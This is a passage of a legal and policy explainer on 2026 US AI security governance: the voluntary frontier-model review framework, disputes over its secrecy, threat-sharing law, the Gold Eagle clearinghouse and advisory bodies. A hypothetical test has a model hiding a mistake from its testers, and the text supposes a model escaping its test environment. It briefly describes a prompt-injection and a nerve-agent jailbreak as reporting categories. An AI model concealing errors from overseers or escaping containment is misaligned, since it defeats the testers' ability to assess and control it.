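Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If Larkfield ignored the framework and released its model, it would not violate the order or face a penalty under it. Larkfield could still choose its own early customers, but it would give up any say in the government's choice of trusted partners and might never learn whether the NSA considers its model covered.

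Section 3(c) prevents officials from using section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but it does not cancel powers they have from other sources. Section 5(a) expressly preserves the authority the law already gives each agency. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable ten days after Trump signed the order, and Anthropic suspended access worldwide, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit for records about the framework. A developer can avoid section 3 by declining to take part, but other laws still apply to it.

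The agencies must also carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so each still needs its own legal authority. Trump cited only the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general, and Protect Democracy alleges that the government has never specified a statutory basis for the framework. This may matter little while officials only invite companies to cooperate, but it would matter a great deal if they used the framework to stop an unwilling developer from supplying a customer.

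Money is another limit. Because the order relies on existing appropriations, the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources agencies would have for technical work such as benchmarking. If the NSA has too few testers to finish reviewing Larkfield's model in 30 days, Larkfield cannot demand a faster review, but it doesn't have to wait for the review to finish because the order requires no clearance.

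### If the government leaks a model

If an official copied Larkfield's weights and sold them, Larkfield could not sue the government for breaking the order's promise of confidentiality. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its staff. Presidents routinely include this clause in executive orders.

Section 5(c) does not remove rights that Larkfield has from other sources, but some are weaker than they look. Prosecutors could charge the official under the Trade Secrets Act, but the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court treated trade secrets as property and held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing them after a statute had guaranteed their confidentiality. Larkfield would have no such statutory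 guarantee under the order.

A nondisclosure agreement would probably serve Larkfield better, if an official with power to bind the government had signed it and it provided for compensation. Even then, Larkfield would get only money, and no court could retrieve weights that a buyer had already copied.

### A framework the public cannot read

The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to The Next Web. On August 3, a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline but declined to describe the result. The next day, White House staff went over the framework with technology companies. They told the companies that the administration would not publish it, as Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and that only companies in the process would get the details.

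Some of the framework's contents leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt open models, whose weights anyone can download. On the same day, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (The Daily Signal, 2026) reported that the administration might later extend the framework to open models.

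Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but that he saw none for hiding how the program works. This distinction is sensible, because a published test could show adversaries which attacks the NSA fears most and help a developer train its model to score just below the threshold. Publishing a timetable or a standard confidentiality clause would carry much less risk, and a small developer would need both to decide whether to take part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) quotes people in the industry as saying that companies left out of the briefing might stay away because they knew too little.

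In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right called for the release of the White House's AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They accepted that officials might withhold some passages but wanted the framework's standards, structure and operating details (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026, published by the advocacy group ARI). On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it.

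Protect Democracy had meanwhile sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The government first released records in mid-September, but officials had blacked out almost all of the 132 pages, as Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On October 30, the government refused to release any part of another 30 records, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There is no sign that the government has published the framework since.

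The refusal did at least produce a list of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a little-known news site, summarises the index in which the government described each one:

| Record | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31, 2026 | 7 pages |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | May 24, 2026 | 7 pages |
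| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners officials had cleared | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 pages |

The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national-security information, although an official had conceded in August that the framework was unclassified. The official added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the document afterwards, or it may contain classified passages that they consider inseparable from the rest.

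The government also claimed the exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice. Courts generally don't let an agency use the privilege for deliberations to hide a policy it has adopted and is applying, so the deliberations claim looks weaker for a finished framework than for a draft. To get a passage released, Protect Democracy would have to defeat every exemption the government claims for it. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by early November.

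The government identified the May 24 draft order as the record covering the legal authority for the framework. The draft dates from three days after the White House dropped the earlier version and includes discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. The government's lawyers therefore considered the question of authority before Trump signed the order, but their answer remains secret.

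### Who has used the framework

The government has not published a list of participants. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the August meeting, but that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Some reports do not distinguish between attending the briefing and agreeing to participate.

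The 28 messages, in which officials told AI labs which partners could have a covered model before its release, are the best evidence that the government has put trusted-partner access into practice. The government withheld the labs' names, but two cases fit the dates. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Protect Democracy alleges that Anthropic's Mythos 5 also returned at first only to partners that agencies had designated, before the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on June 30.

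The earliest message is more than a month older than the August framework. Officials were clearing partners before they had finished writing the rules for doing so, so the framework probably formalised an existing practice. Anthropic's cooperation was also hardly voluntary, since it began with a government restriction.

The index also records the government's argument that it could withhold the partners' names because they came from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director. This suggests that developers proposed their own customers and officials cleared them. This method is practical because the developer already has contracts with these organisations and knows whether they can use the model. But it favours organisations that already buy from leading developers, which may not include rural hospitals.

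Early access is also commercially valuable, because a security company that gets a model two months before its rivals can improve its products first. Those rivals can't tell why officials passed them over or how to qualify. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish selection criteria based on an organisation's function. Officials could do this without revealing the benchmark or any partner's name.

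### Who checks the NSA's test

The federation's main criticism is that if the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, no experts outside the government are in a position to catch a mistake. For example, if the benchmark overlooks attacks on industrial control systems, a model that excels at them could score below the threshold, and the NSA would have no reason to reexamine it.

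The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centers it names already have secure facilities and contracts with the department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do under FedRAMP, the program in which outside assessors examine cloud services before the government uses them.

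The director must already consult several other officials, but they all belong to the executive branch and answer to the same president, so they are a limited check on a decision that the White House wants. The need for secrecy justifies keeping the benchmark from the public, but not from laboratories whose staff already hold security clearances.

Time is a more serious objection, because re-examining every model would use up part of a 30-day window. The government could reduce the delay by having assessors check the benchmark in advance and then review only borderline models. The laboratories' funding is a weakness that is harder to fix. They are independent of developers, but their main customer is the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to find technical errors but less able to resist pressure from the department.

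Other proposals would make the assessors less closely tied to the department. Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, called for an oversight body whose testing could be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of release in the United States, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Developers have also promised to hire outside auditors under a separate accord with the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

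### Models that escape review

The Congressional Research Service identified three ways a voluntary system could miss dangerous models. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

The reported exemption for open models leaves a gap in the scope of early access, which would be especially useful for open models with strong cyber capabilities. The government can test such a model once its weights are public, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but by then attackers have it too. Trusted partners would get no head start, and the developer could not recall the weights if the tests revealed serious risks.

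The review may also be too short. CAISI made its discoveries in ChatGPT Agent only after its release. Thirty days may be enough to find out whether a model can hack into a test network, but not to find everything a patient attacker could do with it.

The White House has defended its restraint on principle, denying in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of AI models and saying that such "government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (quoted in King & Spalding, 2026). A voluntary system also has a practical defence, because only a few developers make the most capable models and the largest attended the August meeting. If those developers keep cooperating, the system could cover most of those models.

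That defence depends on developers' continued cooperation, and a developer has most reason to refuse a review when it expects a bad result or is racing a rival to release. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced a bill to make reviews mandatory, Roll Call (2026) reported on the day Trump signed the order. The bill would put the Energy Department in charge of evaluating advanced AI systems.

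## Channels for sharing threats and vulnerabilities

A bank with early access to a new model may use it to find a serious flaw in its payment software. Other banks probably run the same software, so they need to know about the flaw before an attacker finds it, as do the software's maker and the government. An information-sharing channel is a standing arrangement for passing threat, vulnerability or incident information between companies and agencies. Such channels existed before frontier AI, and unlike testing agreements, they are supported by a federal statute, although it has repeatedly expired.

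### Why companies hesitate to report

A company that reports a security problem to the government takes several risks. Customers whose data appears in the report might sue. Once an agency holds the report, a journalist or a rival can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials could leak any trade secrets in the report, such as how the company's products work. A regulator who reads it might open an investigation.

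Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration agency, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies know little about how the government would protect them and may hesitate most to share flaws that have no fix yet. He cited the SolarWinds case as a warning. After Russian hackers compromised SolarWinds' software, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its security chief over their public statements about its security. The commission dropped the case in 2025, after two years.

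### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce these risks. Lawyers often call it CISA 2015, although it is separate from the agency CISA. Sharing under the Act is voluntary, and the Act protects companies that share either of two kinds of information defined in the U.S. Code (2020).

A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify any item on a list that includes an attacker's probing of a network, a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, and the harm an incident caused, including what the attacker took. The last item is "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", provided no other law forbids its disclosure.

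A "defensive measure" is an action, device, technique or similar step that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The definition in LegalFix's *Definitions* excludes measures that destroy, disable or substantially harm other people's information systems, or give unauthorised access to them. A filter that blocks an attacker's address qualifies, but a program that breaks into the attacker's computer to delete stolen files does not.

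Both definitions depend on what counts as a threat. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that can cause unauthorised harm to its security, availability, confidentiality or integrity. An action that only breaks a consumer's terms of service does not count.

A company that shares indicators or defensive measures under the Act gets these protections:

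- It may share them for a cybersecurity purpose with other companies or the government "notwithstanding any other provision of law", in the words of the U.S. Code. Privacy statutes therefore do not stand in the way, but the company must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.
- Courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit over the sharing. A customer can still sue over the weak security that let the attacker in.
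- Officials must withhold the material from anyone who requests it under federal, state or local disclosure laws. The bill text on Cyber Policy Portal makes them do so "without discretion".
- The company keeps its trade-secret protection and any legal privilege, such as confidentiality between lawyer and client.
- Governments may not directly use the material to regulate a company's lawful activities or to bring an enforcement action.

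The Act also contains a limited antitrust exemption for companies that share with each other.

The word "directly" weakens the protection against regulators. A commission could not base a case on Larkfield's report, but if it learned of the same incident from another source, it could demand Larkfield's records under its own statute. Agencies may also use what they learn from reports when they write cybersecurity rules.

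To be immune from lawsuits, a company that shares an indicator with the government by e-mail, web form or automated feed must generally use the process run by the Department of Homeland Security. The U.S. Code makes exceptions for follow-up discussions of an indicator the company has already shared, and for a regulated company's communications with its own regulator. A developer that first e-mailed an indicator to the NSA could therefore lose its immunity, even if other protections still applied. It would be safer to report through Homeland Security and then talk to the NSA.

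### An Act that keeps expiring

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began. Congress restored it that November and has since renewed it through short extensions, with further gaps. Sources differ on the number of lapses. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports two, while *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) refers to "a handful" in two years.

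The Act was due to expire again on September 30, 2026, but a temporary spending law extended it to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On December 8, House leaders introduced another temporary spending bill, which would extend the Act again and fund the government until March 19, 2027. The Act was still in force that day and would expire three days later unless Congress extended it.

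The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal. Banks, utilities and other industries want the liability protections to run through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Paul's chairmanship is ending, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, to lead the committee when her party takes control of the Senate in 2027.

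If the Act lapses, it still protects information that companies shared before it expired, but not new reports. A security team that discovers an intrusion during a lapse has to ask its lawyers whether it may warn anyone, and the lawyers may need days to answer. Even when the Act is in force, a company has little reason to build an automated feed to the government if its legal protection might end within weeks.

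### The older protection for critical infrastructure

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which has no expiry date, lets companies voluntarily give Homeland Security non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure and ask for that information to be protected. Critical infrastructure means systems, such as the power grid, whose loss would seriously damage national security, the economy or public health. Officials then decide whether each submission qualifies for protection.

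| | 2015 Act | 2002 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Threat indicators and defensive measures | Non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure |
| Recipients | Companies and government agencies | Homeland Security |
| How a company gets protection | It shares in a way that meets the Act's conditions | It requests protection and officials validate the submission |
| Lawsuits | Courts dismiss suits over the sharing | Opponents cannot directly use a good-faith submission in a civil case without the company's consent |
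| Freedom of Information Act | Exempt | Exempt |
| Expiry | December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it | None |

The 2002 Act also makes it a crime for a federal official to knowingly disclose protected material without authority. But it gives the company no general immunity, and the government may still obtain the same facts independently.

An AI developer may have trouble qualifying because the government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, but none specifically for AI. A report on a weakness in a data centre that serves hospitals would probably qualify, but one on an unreleased model that no hospital uses would qualify less easily, unless it described a danger to hospital systems in particular.

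A 2022 law on cyber incidents may also protect a company that voluntarily reports an incident to CISA. The law's text, as posted on CustomsMobile, exempts such reports from disclosure laws and preserves trade-secret protection. These provisions could help a developer after an attack, but they don't cover reports of a dangerous ability found in a laboratory test, because such a finding is not an incident.

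### Industry centers and the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

Companies in many sectors already share warnings through information sharing and analysis centers. Most are non-profit organisations whose members pay dues and agree on rules for passing on information. The centers began after President Bill Clinton encouraged them in a 1998 directive, and banks opened one in 1999. Members create the centers by agreement, but Congress recognised them in the 2015 Act, which tells federal agencies to build, where practicable, on existing sector centers named in the U.S. Code. The Act's protection for sharing between companies also covers the centers' members.

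A threat-sharing center that relies on federal funding can lose it, as the center for state and local governments did in September 2025. That center began charging for membership.

In America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed a center to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the National Cyber Director. Government leadership would be unusual for such a center and might make developers more cautious about sharing with it than with a group they controlled. The proposal is not a statute, and the White House did not mention the center when it launched its AI clearinghouse a year later.

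CISA launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021 to work with companies on planning for and responding to cyberattacks. It has a firmer legal basis than the proposed AI center because Congress had created an office for joint cyber planning inside CISA earlier that year. Participation is voluntary. Members include large technology and security companies, and AI developers have joined its work on AI.

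The collaborative held two exercises on AI incidents in 2024, and in January 2025 it published an AI cybersecurity playbook based on them. About 150 specialists from government and industry contributed. The playbook lists what a company should report about an attack on an AI system or a weakness in one, and explains how CISA would analyse the report and pass it on. It also describes the protections in the 2015 Act. Developers have no legal duty to follow the playbook.

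These exercises and the playbook are the collaborative's clearest results on AI. They show preparation, but not how well the channel would work in a real attack. CISA's capacity has also shrunk. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that Trump had hollowed out the agency, frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators, and ended an important collaboration mechanism. That mechanism was probably the partnership council that Homeland Security closed in 2025. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that CISA was absent from the White House's newest AI security project.

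### The NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023, under its existing cybersecurity mission, to protect AI in national-security systems and defence companies. Congress then provided for the centre in the intelligence authorisation act for 2025. The centre's best-known public work is the guidance it published with CISA and foreign partners on deploying AI systems securely and protecting the data they use. The NSA can also contribute knowledge about foreign hackers that a developer could not gather alone.

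Trump gave the AI Security Center a wider task on June 5, 2026, three days after he signed Executive Order 14409, by issuing National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11). The memorandum is mainly about getting the most advanced models to national-security staff quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump also used it to instruct the NSA's director to help industry secure data centers and advanced AI, working through the AI Security Center.

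This task fits the center well, because developers need help against foreign spies who want their weights. But the memorandum cannot require developers to report thefts or extend the 2015 Act's immunity to emails sent directly to the NSA. Developers might benefit more if the center sends them information, because they can receive a warning about a planned attack without revealing confidential information. The government has not published results from the new task, and much of the work may be secret.

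### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can check and fix them. In section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. According to the Federal Register, the clearinghouse was to coordinate scanning for flaws, confirm which are real, and help get them fixed "in voluntary collaboration" with the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, almost two weeks late.

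K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes two connected platforms. The new one collects reports of software flaws that AI has found, and officials use AI to remove duplicates and rank the rest by urgency. They then send selected reports to VINCE, an existing platform run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988, the center has brought together the people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them. Once the software's maker has a patch, Gold Eagle is supposed to help infrastructure operators decide which patches to install first.

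SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that nobody in the Gold Eagle process can order a company to fix anything. The White House (2026) thanked open-source software groups and infrastructure companies for helping to build the system but did not name them. A senior official said developers' models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would help find flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

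The White House said Gold Eagle uses the government's "existing authorities and resources" but did not list them. It is unclear how the Treasury can direct the university's work. The institute that runs VINCE is a federally funded research center sponsored by the Defense Department, and K&L Gates points out that such centers may work for other agencies only under limited authorities. The arrangement benefits companies because these centers must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private business.

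Gold Eagle's dependence on the 2015 Act is a more immediate problem. A senior official told reporters at the launch that the Act made the clearinghouse possible and that without the Act's renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged", according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. An executive order cannot replace the Act's protections. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) found nothing in the order about shielding submissions from disclosure or barring their use in enforcement.

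Even while the Act is in force, a report to Gold Eagle may not qualify for the Act's protection. K&L Gates questions whether sending a report through a university's platform counts as sharing it with the federal government, and whether it must instead go through Homeland Security's process. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, suggests that contract terms might fill gaps in the protection. Such terms could limit what officials do with a report but could not stop a third party from suing the company.

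The 2015 Act protects sharing a flaw but does not excuse illegal hacking to find it. Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors to decline computer-crime charges against researchers who act in good faith. That policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits, and any administration can change it.

The government has released no figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle has handled or how many of them companies have fixed. At the launch, it said only that the clearinghouse had begun receiving reports. Katie Moussouris, a veteran of vulnerability disclosure who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that officials need to set a baseline now "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

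Security experts disagree about whether the clearinghouse was worth creating. Stamos argued that private companies were already doing the work well and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard have started their own coordination projects. Moussouris doubted that the government could coordinate scanning by researchers who had not joined, and said the CERT Coordination Center lacked the analysts for a program this large. She also questioned the choice of the Treasury, which doesn't have CISA's long relationships with researchers and software makers.

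The experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed were more hopeful about Gold Eagle's advice to defenders. Intelligence agencies may know which industries a foreign government is targeting, and a small water utility with hundreds of patches to install could use that knowledge to decide which to install first. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that telling people about a flaw and what to do about it is "a really important role for the government". Advising defenders is a more modest job than finding and checking the world's software flaws, and the private projects can't easily do it themselves.

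A large collection of unfixed flaws would also attract hackers. In July, officials were still building a way to distribute the information without leaks. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) found no public rule on how long participants must keep a flaw secret, or on whether a software maker may warn customers outside the program. A company would want to know both before deciding whether to report an unfixed flaw.

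### What a developer could safely report

Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to reach the server that holds the weights of Larkfield's unreleased model. He copies four percent of the weights to a rented computer abroad before Larkfield's security team cuts him off. The same week, Larkfield's testers discover that the model can write working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) for 30 of 50 known flaws. It also finds a new flaw in database software that many utilities use. In another test, it hides a mistake from the testers.

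Larkfield wants to tell the government everything. The 2015 Act, if still in force, would probably apply as follows:

| Information | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The rented computer's address and the intruder's method | Yes | They identify the threat |
| How much of the weights file he copied | Yes | It describes the harm from the incident |
| The filter Larkfield used to block him | Yes | It is a defensive measure |
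| The home address of the engineer whose password he stole | No | It is personal information unrelated to the threat, which Larkfield must remove |
| The new database flaw and an exploit that proves it | Yes | They are a vulnerability and a method of exploiting it |
| The model's score of 30 out of 50 | Probably not | It describes an ability, not an attack or a particular flaw |
| The model's concealment of its mistake | Probably not | It did not threaten an information system |
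| A copy of the model for officials to test | No | Nobody needs it to identify the threat |

The score is the hardest item to classify. Larkfield's lawyers could argue that it falls under the catch-all for attributes of a threat, but the Act defines a threat as an action, and a model's ability to write an exploit is not an action. If a customer used the model to break into a hospital, the details of that attack would qualify. An incident in which the model itself left its test environment and entered another system without permission might also qualify.

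Jailbreak reports divide in a similar way. Hidden instructions that make an AI agent send someone's emails to an attacker threaten an information system, so a description of the technique is probably an indicator. A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent may be more dangerous, but it may fall outside the Act because it defeats a safeguard against harmful knowledge without compromising the computer system's security. Querying a model in bulk to copy its abilities may also fall outside the Act if the person breaks only the developer's consumer terms of service.

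The gap covers much of what officials would want to know before a model's release. Larkfield could still send its score to CISA, and the Freedom of Information Act's ordinary exemption for confidential business information might keep the score from the public. But the 2015 Act would not give Larkfield immunity or stop the FTC from using the score against it. The 2002 Act might protect a report on how the model threatens utilities, if Homeland Security accepted the report.

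A careful lawyer would probably have Larkfield divide its report. Larkfield could send details of the theft and the database flaw through Homeland Security's process at once. It could give CAISI the score, the concealed mistake and access to the model under a testing agreement with written limits on their use, or under a CRADA if it wanted the CRADA's statutory protection for confidential information. If Larkfield had neither agreement, officials might learn of the attempt to steal the model within hours but wait weeks to find out what the thief could have done with it.

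## Advisory bodies and task forces

Officials want developers' opinions on what the government should do, as well as facts about attacks. They can ask one company at a time, but they often bring executives and experts together in a group. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires many of these groups to work mostly in public. Whether it covers a group depends on who belongs to the group and what they are there to do.

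### Advising, coordinating and directing

An advisory committee includes people from outside the federal government and gives the president or an agency collective advice, which officials can ignore. A coordinating council brings together organisations, such as agencies and power companies preparing for the same attack, to agree on a plan. Each then carries out its part under its own authority. A directing task force consists of officials who can give orders to federal staff, but who can give orders to a company only if a law authorises it.

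The names of these bodies do not reliably reflect these differences. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is an advisory committee, but members of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council also did a lot of joint planning.

### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act because agencies had accumulated committees that nobody kept track of and industry representatives could use them to shape policy in private. The Act applies when a statute, the president or an agency sets up an advisory group with at least one member who is not a federal officer or employee. It also applies to outside groups that the president or an agency "utilizes", which the Supreme Court read narrowly in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). The Justice Department regularly asked a committee of the American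 Bar Association to rate candidates for judgeships, but the Court held that this did not bring the committee under the Act.

A group covered by the Act has four main obligations:

- **Charter.** Before the first meeting, officials must file a charter that states the committee's purpose, expected cost and duration. Most charters expire after two years unless officials renew them.
- **Balance.** The membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, and special interests must not have inappropriate influence over the advice.
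- **Meetings.** Officials normally announce each meeting at least 15 days ahead, and the public may attend and submit statements. A federal official must be present. The government can close a meeting to discuss classified information or trade secrets, for example, but it has to give its reasons in writing.
- **Records.** Anyone may see the minutes, reports and working papers, apart from material that the Freedom of Information Act exempts.

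Courts can enforce the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement that committees have balanced membership. In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing had broken the Act, partly because all its members came from law enforcement. He blocked the commission's report until it complied, and later allowed publication with a notice of the violation. A panel on AI safety made up only of developers would be open to a similar lawsuit.

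The largest exemption is for groups made up entirely of federal officials. A group can keep this exemption even if outsiders take part in its work. When Vice President Dick Cheney led a task force on energy policy, critics argued that industry lobbyists had participated so heavily that they were effectively members. The federal appeals court in Washington held in *In re Cheney* (2005) that outsiders count as members only if they can vote on or veto the group's decisions.

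The Act also exempts committees of the CIA and the Federal Reserve. A committee of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is exempt if the director determines that national security prevents it from complying. The government's regulations also exclude groups that only exchange facts and meetings where officials want each person's individual view. Subcommittees that report to a full committee generally don't have to meet in public, so members can do most of the drafting in private and approve the result at an open meeting.

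### Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act

Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 gives the Department of Homeland Security a much broader exemption power than other departments have. Its Secretary may set up advisory committees and exempt them from the Federal Advisory Committee Act without having to show that they will handle secrets.

The department must still publish a notice in the Federal Register giving the committee's purpose and membership. This lets the public find out who is advising the department, but neither Act gives the public a right to hear the discussion. The committee ends after two years unless the Secretary extends it in writing, and the Secretary can close it at any time.

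### Bodies that ended and bodies that last

| Body | Created by | Members | Federal Advisory Committee Act | How it ended or continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Advisory Committee | Congress, in a 2021 law | Outside experts, including developers' staff | Applies | Has no two-year expiry |
| AI Safety and Security Board | Homeland Security, on President Biden's order | Chief executives, public officials, academics and civil rights leaders | Exempt under section 871 | Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 |
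| Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council | Homeland Security, in 2006 | Infrastructure companies and government agencies | Exempt under section 871 | Homeland Security ended it in March 2025 |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Congress, in the 2026 defence authorisation act | Defense Department officials | Does not apply | Continues under its statute |

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee in the same law that gave NIST its section on AI. The committee advises the president and the officials who coordinate federal AI research. Its first 27 members, named in 2022, included Jack Clark of Anthropic, executives from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, academics, and people from civil society groups. A president cannot abolish the committee by revoking an order, because Congress required it, but could make it irrelevant, since the Commerce Secretary appoints the members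 and nobody in the government has to follow their advice.

The AI Safety and Security Board had more powerful members but lasted a much shorter time. President Biden called for it in his 2023 executive order on AI, and the Department of Homeland Security announced its 22 members in April 2024, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company. That November, the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that set out what developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators should each do to use AI safely in critical infrastructure.

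In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order and Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The dismissals ended the board nine months after its members were announced. They also stopped the Cyber Safety Review Board, another section 871 committee, in the middle of its investigation into Chinese hackers who had broken into American telephone companies.

The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) was less well known, but companies probably missed it more. Industries such as banking and electricity have councils that represent them on security, and the agencies that work with them have matching councils. CIPAC was the legal framework that let the two sides meet, plan together and agree on advice without public notice. When the Department of Homeland Security closed it in March 2025, the industry councils survived because companies had formed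 them. But their lawyers now had to consider whether a joint meeting with officials would count as an unlawful advisory committee.

Press reports in early 2026 described a planned replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience (ANCHOR). Without a working replacement, agencies can still consult companies one at a time or hold meetings limited to exchanging facts. They can also set up an ordinary advisory committee, which requires a charter and public notices.

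Congress can write detailed requirements into the law that creates a body, as it did for the Defense Department's committee. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* reproduces the text. The committee's tasks include analysing how adversaries might use advanced AI and developing ways to defend against it. It must meet at least once every three months, so a new secretary could not lawfully stop calling meetings. The Deputy Secretary of Defense must report by January 31, 2027.

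### The SI Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, in a Truth Social post on October 4, 2026. He had met AI executives at the White House the week before. Its four leaders are:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce

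The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

The post assigned the SI Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and its dealings with developers, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations. It did not explain what the group could do if one of them refused to cooperate. In *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, Stan (2026) described the group as having no statutory authority, budget or place in government.

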